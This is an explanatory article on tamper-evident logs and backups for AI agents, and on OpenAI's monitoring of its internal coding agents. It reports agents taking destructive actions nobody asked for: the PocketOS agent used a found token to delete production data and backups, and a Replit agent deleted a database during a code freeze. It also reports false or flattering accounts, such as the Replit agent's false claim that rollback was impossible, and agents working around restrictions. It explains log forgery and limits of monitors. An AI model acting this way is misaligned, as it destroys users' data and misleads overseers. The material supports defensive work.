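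A saved hash covers only the entries before it. If the auditor has 08d7 and the agent then adds 50 entries, a forger can rewrite those 50 freely. Cutting entries off the end is even simpler, because the remaining chain is still valid.

### Proving one entry without showing the rest

To check one entry against the final hash of a chain, a verifier has to go through every later entry. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated that a classic hash chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that a random event was in a log of 80 million events, while their own design needed 3 kilobytes.

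A tamper-evident log can use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. For four entries with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the next level of the tree contains *H*(*a*, *b*) and *H*(*c*, *d*). Hashing those two together gives the root, *r*, which depends on all four entries.

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the company supplies the entry, the hash *a*, and the hash *H*(*c*, *d*). The auditor hashes the entry to get *b*, combines it with *a*, combines the result with *H*(*c*, *d*), and compares the outcome with the root. This is called an inclusion proof, and it reveals nothing to the auditor about the text of entries 1, 3 and 4.

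An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. A log of one million entries has about 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, are enough to prove that any one entry is in the log.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log begins with all the entries of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the auditor has saved the root *r* of the four-entry log, and the log has since grown to six entries. The company sends *p*, the combined hash of entries 5 and 6, and the auditor checks that *H*(*r*, *p*) equals the new root. Other lengths take more hashes, but *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* gives a limit of three per level, which is at most about 60 for a million entries.

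Crosby and Wallach assumed that the server keeping the log might itself be dishonest. In their design, the server signs a new root after every event. Whoever submitted the event immediately passes the signed root to auditors, who demand proofs that the roots agree with each other. The design requires at least one honest auditor.

The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency. A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority has vouched for it, but a criminal can trick an authority into issuing them a certificate for a bank's address. Certificate Transparency publishes certificates in append-only logs built on Merkle trees. Nordberg (2014) pointed out in *Auditable logs?* that this is the approach Crosby and Wallach described. A bank that monitors the logs can discover a bad certificate for its address, but the Internet Engineering Task Force's *Certificate Transparency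 Version 2.0* explains that the logs don't stop anyone from issuing one. *Right to History* (2026) proposes the same kind of log for the actions of AI agents.

### Where to keep the latest hash

Agent Flight Recorder builds a tree from every 100 events and links it to the previous batch. If *M*ₜ is the root of batch *t*, the recorder computes

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁)

and publishes *R*ₜ on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain, so that no single party can easily rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this anchoring. Only the 32-byte value and a pointer to the previous one go on the ledger.

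More frequent anchoring costs more but leaves a shorter stretch of log for a forger to rewrite. These are the costs for 100,000 events, assuming one event per second:

| Events per anchor | Time between anchors | Cost on a cheaper second-layer network | Cost on Ethereum itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

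Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation used by 100 transactions on a test network but assumed the prices. Agents also don't act once per second. The migration agent might wait an hour for one large table to copy, so it should anchor after a set time as well as after a set number of events. The company could also delay an anchor until it had altered the log, and an outsider would notice only by watching for gaps between anchors.

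#### One log for the engineer, another for the customer

A company could also mount a split-view attack by keeping two logs, showing its engineers the one with the missing rows and the customer a clean one. Each log would be valid on its own, so each party could receive correct proofs for years. According to *Fortress* (2026), existing transparency systems handle this by publishing roots on a public bulletin board or by having users exchange the roots they have seen. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis, found that passing signed roots to an honest monitor is enough for the monitor to detect a log with two histories.

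A blockchain can serve as the bulletin board, and so can a witness, an independent party that watches one log. The witness stores the last root it saw. When the log publishes a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof, signs the root only if the proof is correct, and publishes its signature somewhere the log's operator can't write. An operator that later rewrites an old entry can't produce a proof that connects the witness's stored root to the new log.

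An AI system's log can fork into two histories without fraud. *VCT* (2026), which adapts these methods to chatbot transcripts, warns that the usual interpretation of a fork doesn't carry over directly to conversations. For example, an agent restored from a checkpoint legitimately starts a second branch. The harness should log the restore and keep the abandoned branch, including the record of any payment made there.

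Most companies probably don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper when two organisations already agree on an auditor. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between parties who haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. Their comparison is theoretical, since they didn't build the alternatives. For the migration, emailing the latest hash to an auditor every hour would give most of the protection a blockchain would.

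### What the tampering tests measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two, and checked whether their program noticed.

| Change | Chain only | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

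There were no false alarms, and an ordinary log without hashes revealed none of the changes. The 90% falls short of 100% only because no later event stores the hash of the last one. The trees detect changes to the last event too, because they store its hash when the batch ends.

The 100% in the middle column applies only to an attacker who edits the log without recalculating the other hashes. The editing tests evidently used such an attacker, since recalculating the hashes would have defeated the chain at every position. The test with a second history is closer to a competent attack, and only the anchor detected it. Even in that test, the perfect score mainly confirms that the program works as intended, because different data is bound to give a different hash.

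The recorder adds little time. An event took a median of 48 microseconds to record, compared with 20 for ordinary logging, and used 512 bytes of storage, compared with 272. (The paper's abstract describes the 48 microseconds and 512 bytes as overhead added by the recorder, but in the paper's measurements they are totals.) Preparing the blockchain transaction at the end of a batch took about 30 milliseconds.

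### Making the log harder to rewrite

It is better to prevent someone from rewriting the log than to discover it later. The common protections differ mainly in who can still bypass them.

| Protection | What it blocks | Who can still rewrite the log |
|---|---|---|
| File permissions | Programs under other user accounts | Anything running under the account that owns the log |
| Append-only file attribute | Edits by ordinary accounts, including the owner's | An administrator, who can remove the attribute |
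| Write-once storage | Changes and deletions during a set period | Someone with full control of the storage system |
| A separate writer on another machine | Edits from the agent's machine | Whoever runs the other machine |
| A signing key the agent doesn't hold | Forged entries and rebuilt chains | Whoever holds the key |

File permissions give little protection when the harness and the agent's tools share one account, because the tools have the same access to the log as the harness. Pirch and colleagues found that most agents keep a simple JSON log without the safeguards that operating systems give their own logs, and they could tamper with log files in three of the four agents they tested. On Linux, the command `chattr +a` makes a file append-only. This stops a confused or hijacked agent with an ordinary account from rewriting the log, but many developers let agents run commands as an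 administrator, who can remove the restriction.

Write-once storage is more secure if the agent's credentials can't change the storage settings. But many write-once products use software to prevent overwriting on ordinary disks, so an insider with full privileges and access to the disks can still bypass the protection.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run and keeps a hash chain of those decisions on a different machine from the agent. A privileged user of that machine could still replace the entire chain, so operators can copy the chain's latest hash to locked storage or a transparency log. To protect privacy, the service can also erase the encrypted contents of old entries without breaking the chain, because the hashes don't cover the encrypted data.

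Including a secret key in the hash formula prevents the forgery in the table 87 example, because a forger without the key can't calculate the hashes in the right-hand column. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on ten-entry logs with five kinds of tampering, 100 times each, and detected all 500 attempts. In the cleverest kind, the attacker forged the first entry and updated the link to it in the second. None of the five kinds involved cutting entries off the end of the log, which a key alone wouldn't reveal.

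Anyone who can check a keyed hash can also forge one, because both tasks use the same key. A digital signature avoids this by using a private key to sign and a public key to check. The company should keep the private key on a machine the agent can't reach, and that machine should refuse to sign two different entries for the same position. Without that check, an attacker who controls the harness could request signatures for a rewritten history.

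Even with all of these measures, the company may still control its own evidence. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log in the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator. A separate writer with its own key is probably enough for the engineer, whose main worry is a mistake by the agent or an injected instruction. But a customer suing over lost invoices would want the hash that went to the auditor.

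### What an intact chain doesn't prove

#### True entries

A hash chain protects whatever the harness wrote, including falsehoods. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed this by adding a hash chain to the harness of Aider, a coding agent, and then making the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed every check in all 28 runs.

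Dai and colleagues detected all 28 by keeping a second record that the harness could not access. They routed the model's traffic through a separate program that logged every request and reply, and they also logged every process that started and every file that changed. A script then compared the two records. Anything found only in the second record was an omission, and anything found only in the harness's record was an invention or an alteration.

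They also tested this on 84 runs with a model from another company, after fixing the comparison rules in advance. The script found 64 of 66 planted changes. It flagged no invented entries in the 84 original records, but it did find real omissions. When the model requested several tool calls at once, SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This and a similar problem left tool calls missing from its records in 19 of 28 runs, without any attack or tampering.

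A ledger of model traffic can't reveal a false result in the record if the harness also sent that result to the model. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a passed one before the result reached the model or the record, so the ledger contained the false result too. The process log still held the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. In the migration, the database server's own log of commands could serve the same purpose.

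These tasks lasted seven minutes at most, and the script needs a short set of rules for each record format. But it fills a common gap. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

#### Complete records

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical firm that states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, passes every check, and lists three emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route the log doesn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

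Zhao proves that examining the agent's own log cannot settle such a question. Suppose that in one month the agent sent three approved emails and logged them all, and that in another it also sent a fourth, without approval, and didn't log it. The log, its signatures and its saved hashes are identical in both months, so any method that reads only these must return the same result for both. If it confirms the firm's statement for the first month, it wrongly confirms it for the second.

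The statement is easier to disprove than to confirm. One unapproved email in the gateway's records would disprove it, if the list of approvals is complete. To confirm it, the firm must match every email at the gateway to an approval. Confirming that the agent followed the engineer's rule about deletion would mean comparing the old server's own list of deletions with the approvals, since the agent's log might omit a deletion.

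Approvals also need an independent source. In Zhao's example, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no matching record. The log entry shows only that the agent's interface recorded a click. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise advise that the approval field carry a cryptographic signature tying the approver to the exact action.

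The Flight Recorder is not designed for completeness. It can reveal that a whole batch of events is missing, but not that a single action bypassed it. An event can also be lost before it is hashed, for example when several programs write to one log at once.

#### Somebody to check

Crosby and Wallach write, "Tamper-evidence requires auditing." If nobody ever compares the saved hash with the log, the altered entry for table 87 will mislead the engineer just as it would in a plain text file. A program can make that comparison every few minutes.

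Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking its hashes. Dai and colleagues gave three language models 115 records with one planted change each, along with the unaltered originals. Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 85% but also suspected 42% of the originals. Twenty human volunteers, deciding by majority in groups of three, caught 37%. The models were much better at using a record to work out what had gone wrong in a run, succeeding in 74 to 91% of cases. Readers are useful for explaining a failure once a program has confirmed that the record is intact.

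### Two drafts submitted to the IETF

Regulators have begun to require logs from some AI systems, but companies still have no common way to store them or prove they are intact. Two proposals at the IETF address this, but both are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that expire after six months and are not standards.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a file format for agent sessions, so that an auditor could read logs from different companies with the same software. A record holds a session's messages, tool calls, tool results and system events in order. The format also has a place for the model's reasoning, which Agent Flight Recorder lacks. A signature covers the record, and an optional field names the program that made the record, rather than the agent that did the work.

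The format's first goal is to assure readers that the recorded conversation took place as shown. A signature can't do this alone, because a harness can sign a false record. Birkholz and colleagues therefore designed the format to work with remote attestation, in which a computer provides signed evidence about the software it is running. An auditor could then check that the recording program was the published version. The signature doesn't cover a short summary attached to each record, which contains the session's identifier and start time. Someone could change the summary without invalidating the signature, so an auditor should take these details from the record itself. The February 2026 version expired on 29 August.

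The IETF's *The Agent Record* (2026) describes a registry that keeps a hash-chained log for each agent and, in the working version, signs a new Merkle root every five minutes for independent witnesses to check. When the registry accepts an event, it should return a signed receipt. If the event never appears in the log, the agent's owner can publish the receipt as evidence that the registry dropped it. Neither the log nor the receipts can reveal an action that the agent never reported.

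The draft also lets an agent record the hash of its memory file in the log at the end of a session and check at the start of the next that the file hasn't changed. This would reveal an instruction that an attacker had written directly into the file, but not one that the agent had copied there before recording the hash. The draft tells agents to treat recalled memory as data to evaluate again, and never as instructions.

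A program that checks one of these logs must return one of four verdicts. "Witnessed" requires a signature from a witness the reader has chosen, who has followed the log since an earlier root. "Consistent-unwitnessed" means that the proofs are correct but no such witness has confirmed them, and "diverged" means that something doesn't match. "Unanchored" means that everything matches, but the only keys used to check it came with the log. A forger can get this verdict by signing an invented history with a new key and sending both together.

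The project's own checking program contained this mistake. Within a day of each other, two outside reviewers each found a case in which it trusted a key supplied with the log it was checking. The developers then found another, along with an arithmetic error that let a forger fake both kinds of proof by claiming that a log had more than about four billion entries. The registry serves more than 600 agents, but as of the August 2026 version, nobody outside the project had built a working checker from the draft. That version expires on 13 February 2027.

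## The PocketOS deletion and backups an agent can reach

Even an intact log can't restore the rows of an emptied table, so a company also needs backups that its agent can't reach. PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. In April 2026 it discovered that its coding agent could delete its backups along with its database.

### One request to Railway

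The agent was Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, it was doing a routine task in staging, the test version of PocketOS's system. The company's founder, Crane, described what happened next in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch in staging and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
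2. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that gives a program access to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent Railway's API a single `volumeDelete` request with the token and the volume's ID.
4. The API deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, which contained the customers' live data, and Railway stored the volume's backups with it.

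Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

Abdelwahab, an engineer in Railway's developer relations team, describes the request the same way in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A person who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to cancel, but the older API route that the agent used had no such delay. The token also gave access to everything in PocketOS's account.

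Railway's *Public API* describes project tokens that work in only one environment, such as staging, so Crane went too far in complaining that every Railway token was "effectively root", with unlimited power. But none of the token types that Abdelwahab lists for customers' own scripts is limited to one kind of operation. Even a narrower token for changing production domains could presumably have deleted a production volume. In the forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, another customer, dimau, asked for a read-only token to give to an agent and learned that Railway had none. The reply suggested telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, but that kind of rule had already failed to protect Summer Yue's inbox.

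### What PocketOS got back

Reports of the outcome differ mostly because they describe different days. On Saturday, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and customers were arriving to pick up cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

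On Sunday Crane announced that the data had been restored. Both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). A Railway employee told Chandler (2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*) that much of the earlier delay arose because a support engineer thought somebody was already working on the ticket.

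Chandler's 4 May article nevertheless gives the three-month-old backup as the final remedy. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss" and does not mention a recovery. Both accounts match the situation on Saturday better than on Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab also writes that the customer has all of it back. Neither company has published row counts or the age of the recovered copy, so the claim of a full recovery depends on their statements.

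It is also unclear which copy Railway used. Abdelwahab says the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. But he also says the deletion made the customer's backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which suggests that some of those survived too. Either way, Railway's staff could reach a copy that survived the deletion made with PocketOS's token.

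PocketOS couldn't have counted on this. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same API call and asked Railway in a forum post for any snapshot it might have. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*).

Railway has since closed this route. By 1 May, volumes deleted through the API stayed recoverable for 48 hours, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting those volumes' backups, and plans to make each token's permissions clearer when a customer creates it.

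He also recommends connecting agents through Railway's own server for AI tools, which issues short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of operations. An agent can still misuse an operation it is allowed to perform, so his conclusion that an agent using the server can't "go rogue" is too strong. The server also doesn't help much while an old, powerful token is still in a file on the agent's machine.

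### Replit and DataTalks.Club

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose platform builds and hosts software. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live company database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, even though Lemkin had told it not to proceed without human approval. It then told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

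In March 2026 Alexey Grigorev, founder of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, described how the site lost its production database. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file that lists everything it manages, and Grigorev had left that file on his old computer. Terraform therefore treated the existing infrastructure as missing, and the agent created duplicates. While removing the duplicates, the agent loaded the old state file and ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything the file lists.

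The database's automatic snapshots disappeared too. But Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the site, found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account. Chandler reports that AWS restored the data within 24 hours, after Grigorev upgraded to a support plan with faster responses.

| Case | What the agent deleted | What survived | Why it survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A volume and access to its backups | A copy that Railway's staff could restore | PocketOS's token gave no control over it |
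| Replit | The contents of a live database | Earlier versions saved by the platform | The agent's database commands did not remove them |
| DataTalks.Club | The database and its visible snapshots | A snapshot inside AWS | Grigorev's credentials gave no access to it |

A checkpoint protects data from an agent only if the agent's permissions don't extend to the checkpoint. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both had backups, but in each case the credentials that could delete the database could also delete the backups. The hosting companies happened to have kept other copies for their own reasons, which customers can't always rely on. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed its database, and backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (the quotation means "The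 database is destroyed. I am to blame").

### Keeping a copy out of reach

The relevant permissions include any that the agent can find. PocketOS never meant to give its agent the domain token, but the token was on the same machine. A company planning its backups should therefore list every password and token the agent could read, and work out what each can delete.

#### Separate credentials

The company in the migration example could run a backup program on another machine, under a separate account. The program would read the production database and write copies to storage that the agent's credentials can't open. It should have permission to add copies but not delete them, so that a fault in the program can't destroy older ones.

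Storing the copies with another provider also protects against the host's mistakes. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets. The fund had copies in more than one Google region, but a backup with a third party saved its data, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). On 20 May 2026 Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline. A Railway volume backup is little help during such an outage, because customers can restore it only into the same project and environment.

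Railway's *Backups* includes that restriction and still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* describes an API request that deletes a backup directly. In September, Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) announced terminal commands that let people and agents manage backups and their schedules. These commands are useful for an agent that looks after a database, but they also make it easier for the agent to interfere with the backups by mistake.

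#### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, the host schedules a requested deletion for later. Abdelwahab explains that when a customer deletes a Railway volume, a program calculates the deletion time and marks the volume, and the customer can cancel before that time. The delay protects the data only if the agent's credentials can't shorten it.

Somebody also has to notice the deletion before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour delay ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, 15 hours before an engineer returns at 9 a.m. on Monday. Railway emails the customer a restoration link, which helps if somebody reads that inbox at weekends.

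The protection also covers only certain ways of losing data. In May, a customer replaced a volume and lost its contents. The reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, offered the 48-hour window if the customer had deleted the old volume, but not if they had wiped it. Another customer lost bookings and financial records to `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE`, a command that removes a group of tables in the database. The customer cited the PocketOS recovery and asked Railway to check its disaster backups. The reply to docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, explained that Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume, but this volume was intact and a valid command had removed the data.

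#### Immutable backups

An immutable backup is kept on write-once storage until a set date. It would survive if nobody noticed the damage over a long weekend, or if someone tried to delete it with a stolen token. However, the company pays for storage it can't free up early, and it may have to keep personal data that a customer has asked it to erase. A retention period of a few weeks is a reasonable compromise if the company usually discovers damage within days. Railway's API can lock a backup to stop it from expiring, but the lock may not block a request to delete it.

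#### Split development and production databases

After the Replit incident, chief executive Amjad Masad announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. This separation lets an agent test a risky change on made-up customer records. PocketOS already had a staging environment, but the token the agent used worked in both environments, so the separation didn't stop it. The migration agent should test its changes on a copy of the database, using a password that works only on that copy.

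### How much a restore loses

Let *b* be the age of the newest clean backup when the damage happens, and *d* the time until somebody notices the damage and restores the backup. A full restore then discards

*b* + *d*

hours of work. With daily backups, *b* is at most 24 hours, but *d* has no such limit. The backup must also still exist after *b* + *d* hours.

Suppose the company takes 20 orders an hour and uses Railway's backup schedules, which keep daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. The daily backup runs at 2 a.m., and the weekly one at the same time on Sundays. At 3 p.m. on a Monday, an agent's script scrambles the delivery addresses in the orders table.

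| When somebody notices | Newest clean backup | Hours discarded | Orders discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Monday, 2 a.m. | 13 | 260 |
| Friday, 3 p.m. | Monday, 2 a.m. | 109 | 2,180 |
| The following Monday, 3 p.m. | Sunday, 2 a.m., before the damage | 205 | 4,100 |
| After 100 days | None | No restore possible | – |

By the following Monday, the clean daily backup has expired, so the company has to use the older weekly one. PocketOS, by contrast, noticed the deletion within ten minutes, so *d* was tiny, but the newest backup it could reach was three months old.

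On Friday, the company can avoid discarding all 2,180 orders by restoring Monday's backup beside the live database and copying only the addresses back. It would still have to recover the addresses for orders placed after the backup some other way. Railway's point-in-time recovery makes this easier because it restores to a separate service and leaves the original database in place. It also lets the company choose a moment just before the script ran, which reduces *b* to almost nothing.

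All of this assumes that the backups work. Grigorev now tests a restore every day. In such a drill, a program loads the newest backup into an isolated database, counts the rows, checks the date of the latest order and records how long the process took. Crane would have learned from a drill that his newest usable backup was three months old, provided the drill treated the original volume as lost. Restoring a snapshot stored with that volume would have worked on Thursday, but not on Friday, after the volume was deleted.

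### What a restore can't undo

Restoring a database from an old backup doesn't undo what has happened outside it since the backup was made. While PocketOS was running on the old backup, its payment processor, Stripe, was still billing some newer customers who had no account in the restored database. Crane expected it to take weeks to reconcile the database with Stripe's records, which had also helped him rebuild the missing bookings.

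A company can refund a payment through a new transaction, but it can't recall an email or a password that an agent has sent to a stranger. Restoring a backup can also cause new harm. If a company sends 300 invoices after Monday's backup and restores that backup on Friday, the database will list them as unsent, and the billing program may send them again and perhaps charge the customers twice. The engineer should switch off outgoing emails and payments before the restore, then compare the database with the mail server's and the payment processor's records before switching emails and payments back on. Requiring approval before an agent takes an irreversible action is safer still.

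### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and its answer made the incident famous. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether other environments used the same volume, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this as a written confession and proof that the agent had ignored its safety rules.

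The agent wrote this after the deletion, in reply to an angry customer's question. The model could read the earlier commands and rules in its context window, so it may well have reported those correctly. But a model has no stored memory of why it chose an action, and it can easily write a plausible reason afterwards. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes a similar point, and adds that agents can flatter or appease the user. The model may have apologized because the conversation called for an apology.

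The agent also overstates its violation in the confession. The rule it quotes from its system instructions prohibits "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them, and a request to delete a Railway volume isn't a git command. The agent didn't literally break the rule, though a careful reader would probably have extended it to this case.

Replit's agent gave a similar explanation, claiming that it had "panicked". That claim is hard to verify, but Lemkin could check the agent's statement about the rollback, which was false. If he had believed it, he might have given up on data that was still recoverable.

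The host's records are better evidence of what happened. Railway published the request, which identifies the operation and the volume, and Railway's access records could connect the request to a token and a time. These records can't show that an AI agent sent the request, because Railway's API treated it like one from any other program with the same token. If PocketOS had given the agent its own token, the records could at least have distinguished the agent's requests from those of the company's other programs.

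The host's records also can't show why the agent carried out the deletion. Abdelwahab writes that the agent considered it a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem, but that explanation presumably came from Crane's post. To investigate the reason, PocketOS would need Cursor's session log from before the deletion, with the error message, the search for a token, and any reasoning the model wrote at the time. Neither Crane nor Railway has published that log.

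### Who was to blame

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. He objected that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands but relied on instructions that the model could disregard. He considered Railway's failures arguably worse, because they put every customer at risk. Cooper put more of the responsibility on PocketOS in a statement to Leib, describing a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token. But Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens steered customers towards more access than they needed.

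Many commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, blamed Crane. He had left a powerful token where the agent could find it, had no independent recent backup, and accepted almost no responsibility in his post. Others replied that he had trusted Cursor's advertising, and that customers have to trust vendors about many things they can't inspect. By the end of April, Tom's Hardware had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

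The earlier deletion on 13 April supports Crane's case against Railway. That customer described choosing the wrong volume and didn't mention an agent, and the same API call destroyed the data just as quickly. The call was a danger to anyone with a token, and Railway could remove that danger for all its customers with one change. Still, Railway's documentation had warned that the call was permanent and that wiping a volume deleted its backups. PocketOS could have kept a copy elsewhere without waiting for Railway.

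The agent's part is harder to judge. An employee who searched an unrelated file for a token and deleted a volume on a guess would have committed serious misconduct, but a company can't discipline a model into being careful, and PocketOS had already paid for what Crane called the best model on the market. Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent couldn't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Several commenters doubted that confirmations in general would help, since an agent can send a second request to confirm the first. One commenter had built an API that first returned a list of what it would delete and a one-time code for going ahead. That might have been enough here if the list had included the word "production", because the agent was apparently trying to delete a test volume. It would not stop an agent from deliberately deleting production data.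 A token without permission to delete would prevent the deletion in either case.

Grigorev mostly blamed himself. He wrote that he had relied too much on the agent to run Terraform commands, and that delegating the `destroy` command had removed the last layer of safety. Besides the daily restore tests, he added backups in more places and turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. Chandler points out that none of these preventive measures changed Claude Code.

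## OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents

A backup helps only if somebody notices the damage before the backup expires. OpenAI's employees use coding agents too much for people to read everything the agents do, so one of OpenAI's own models reads it and passes suspicious cases to people. OpenAI described this system in March 2026. Tarre explains in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) that these agents are a sensitive case because they can access some company systems, read the code behind the safeguards, and sometimes try to change it.

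### What the monitor reads, and when

In March the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model. The monitor reads the agent's whole trajectory, which consists of the inputs, chain of thought, actions and results in one session. The chain of thought is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it acts or answers. The monitor looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with OpenAI's security and compliance rules. If it finds any, it assigns a category and a severity level and alerts the staff responsible. OpenAI reserves the highest level for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, in which an agent secretly and consistently works towards a goal of its own. People read only the sessions that the monitor flags, which protects employees' privacy.

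The monitor reviews a session within 30 minutes of its end. An OpenAI researcher who works on the system said the more severe cases are sent to human reviewers within the same 30 minutes, so the alert presumably goes out as soon as the monitor finishes. The 30 minutes don't include the time a person needs to read the case and act on it.

This differs from LogAct, where Voters judge each action before it runs. If the migration agent emptied a table on Monday afternoon and its session ended on Wednesday night, a monitor that waited for the session to end would read the command more than two days late. A long run therefore needs reviews at intervals, perhaps every half-hour. Even half-hourly reviews would have been too slow to stop the PocketOS agent, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

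Even a late review lets people revoke a password, restore a backup or remove the cause. OpenAI found that its agents were sometimes too willing to work around restrictions to finish a user's task. In one case the developer's instructions had encouraged this. OpenAI rewrote the instructions, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them.

Blocking would prevent more harm, but every action would have to wait until the monitor had checked it. If each check took five seconds and the migration agent took 2,000 actions, the checks would add nearly three hours to a three-day job. That delay is tolerable for the migration, but a programmer waiting for an answer might switch the monitor off. A false alarm would also be more disruptive, because it would stop legitimate work instead of taking up ten minutes of a reviewer's time. OpenAI hopes to make its monitor fast enough to check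 some actions before they run.

### How false alarms swamp reviewers

Over five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them because OpenAI's testers had deliberately provoked the agents (red-teaming). No real conversation reached the highest severity level. The monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the remainder came from custom or local setups.

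A thousand alerts is very few for so many sessions. Suppose there were 20 million sessions and an agent seriously misbehaved in 200 of them, or one in 100,000. A monitor that catches 99% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones would catch 198 of the 200. It would also flag almost 200,000 good sessions, so only about one alert in a thousand would be real misbehaviour. At ten minutes per alert, reading them all would take 38 people working full-time for the five months.

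The company can set the monitor to raise an alarm only on stronger evidence, but the monitor will then miss more misbehavior. The second and third rows below illustrate this with invented catch rates.

| Bad sessions caught | Good sessions wrongly flagged | Total alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 of 200 | 1% | about 200,000 | 0.1% | 33,000 hours |
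| 180 of 200 | 0.1% | about 20,000 | 0.9% | 3,400 hours |
| 100 of 200 | 0.005% | 1,100 | 9% | 180 hours |

OpenAI's figures are closest to the last row. If there were 20 million sessions, its monitor raised a moderate alert on at most one good session in 20,000, even if every alert was false. That is about seven alerts a day, which a small team can read properly. But the monitor in the last row misses half the bad sessions, and OpenAI acknowledges it cannot yet confidently measure how much its own monitor misses in real traffic.

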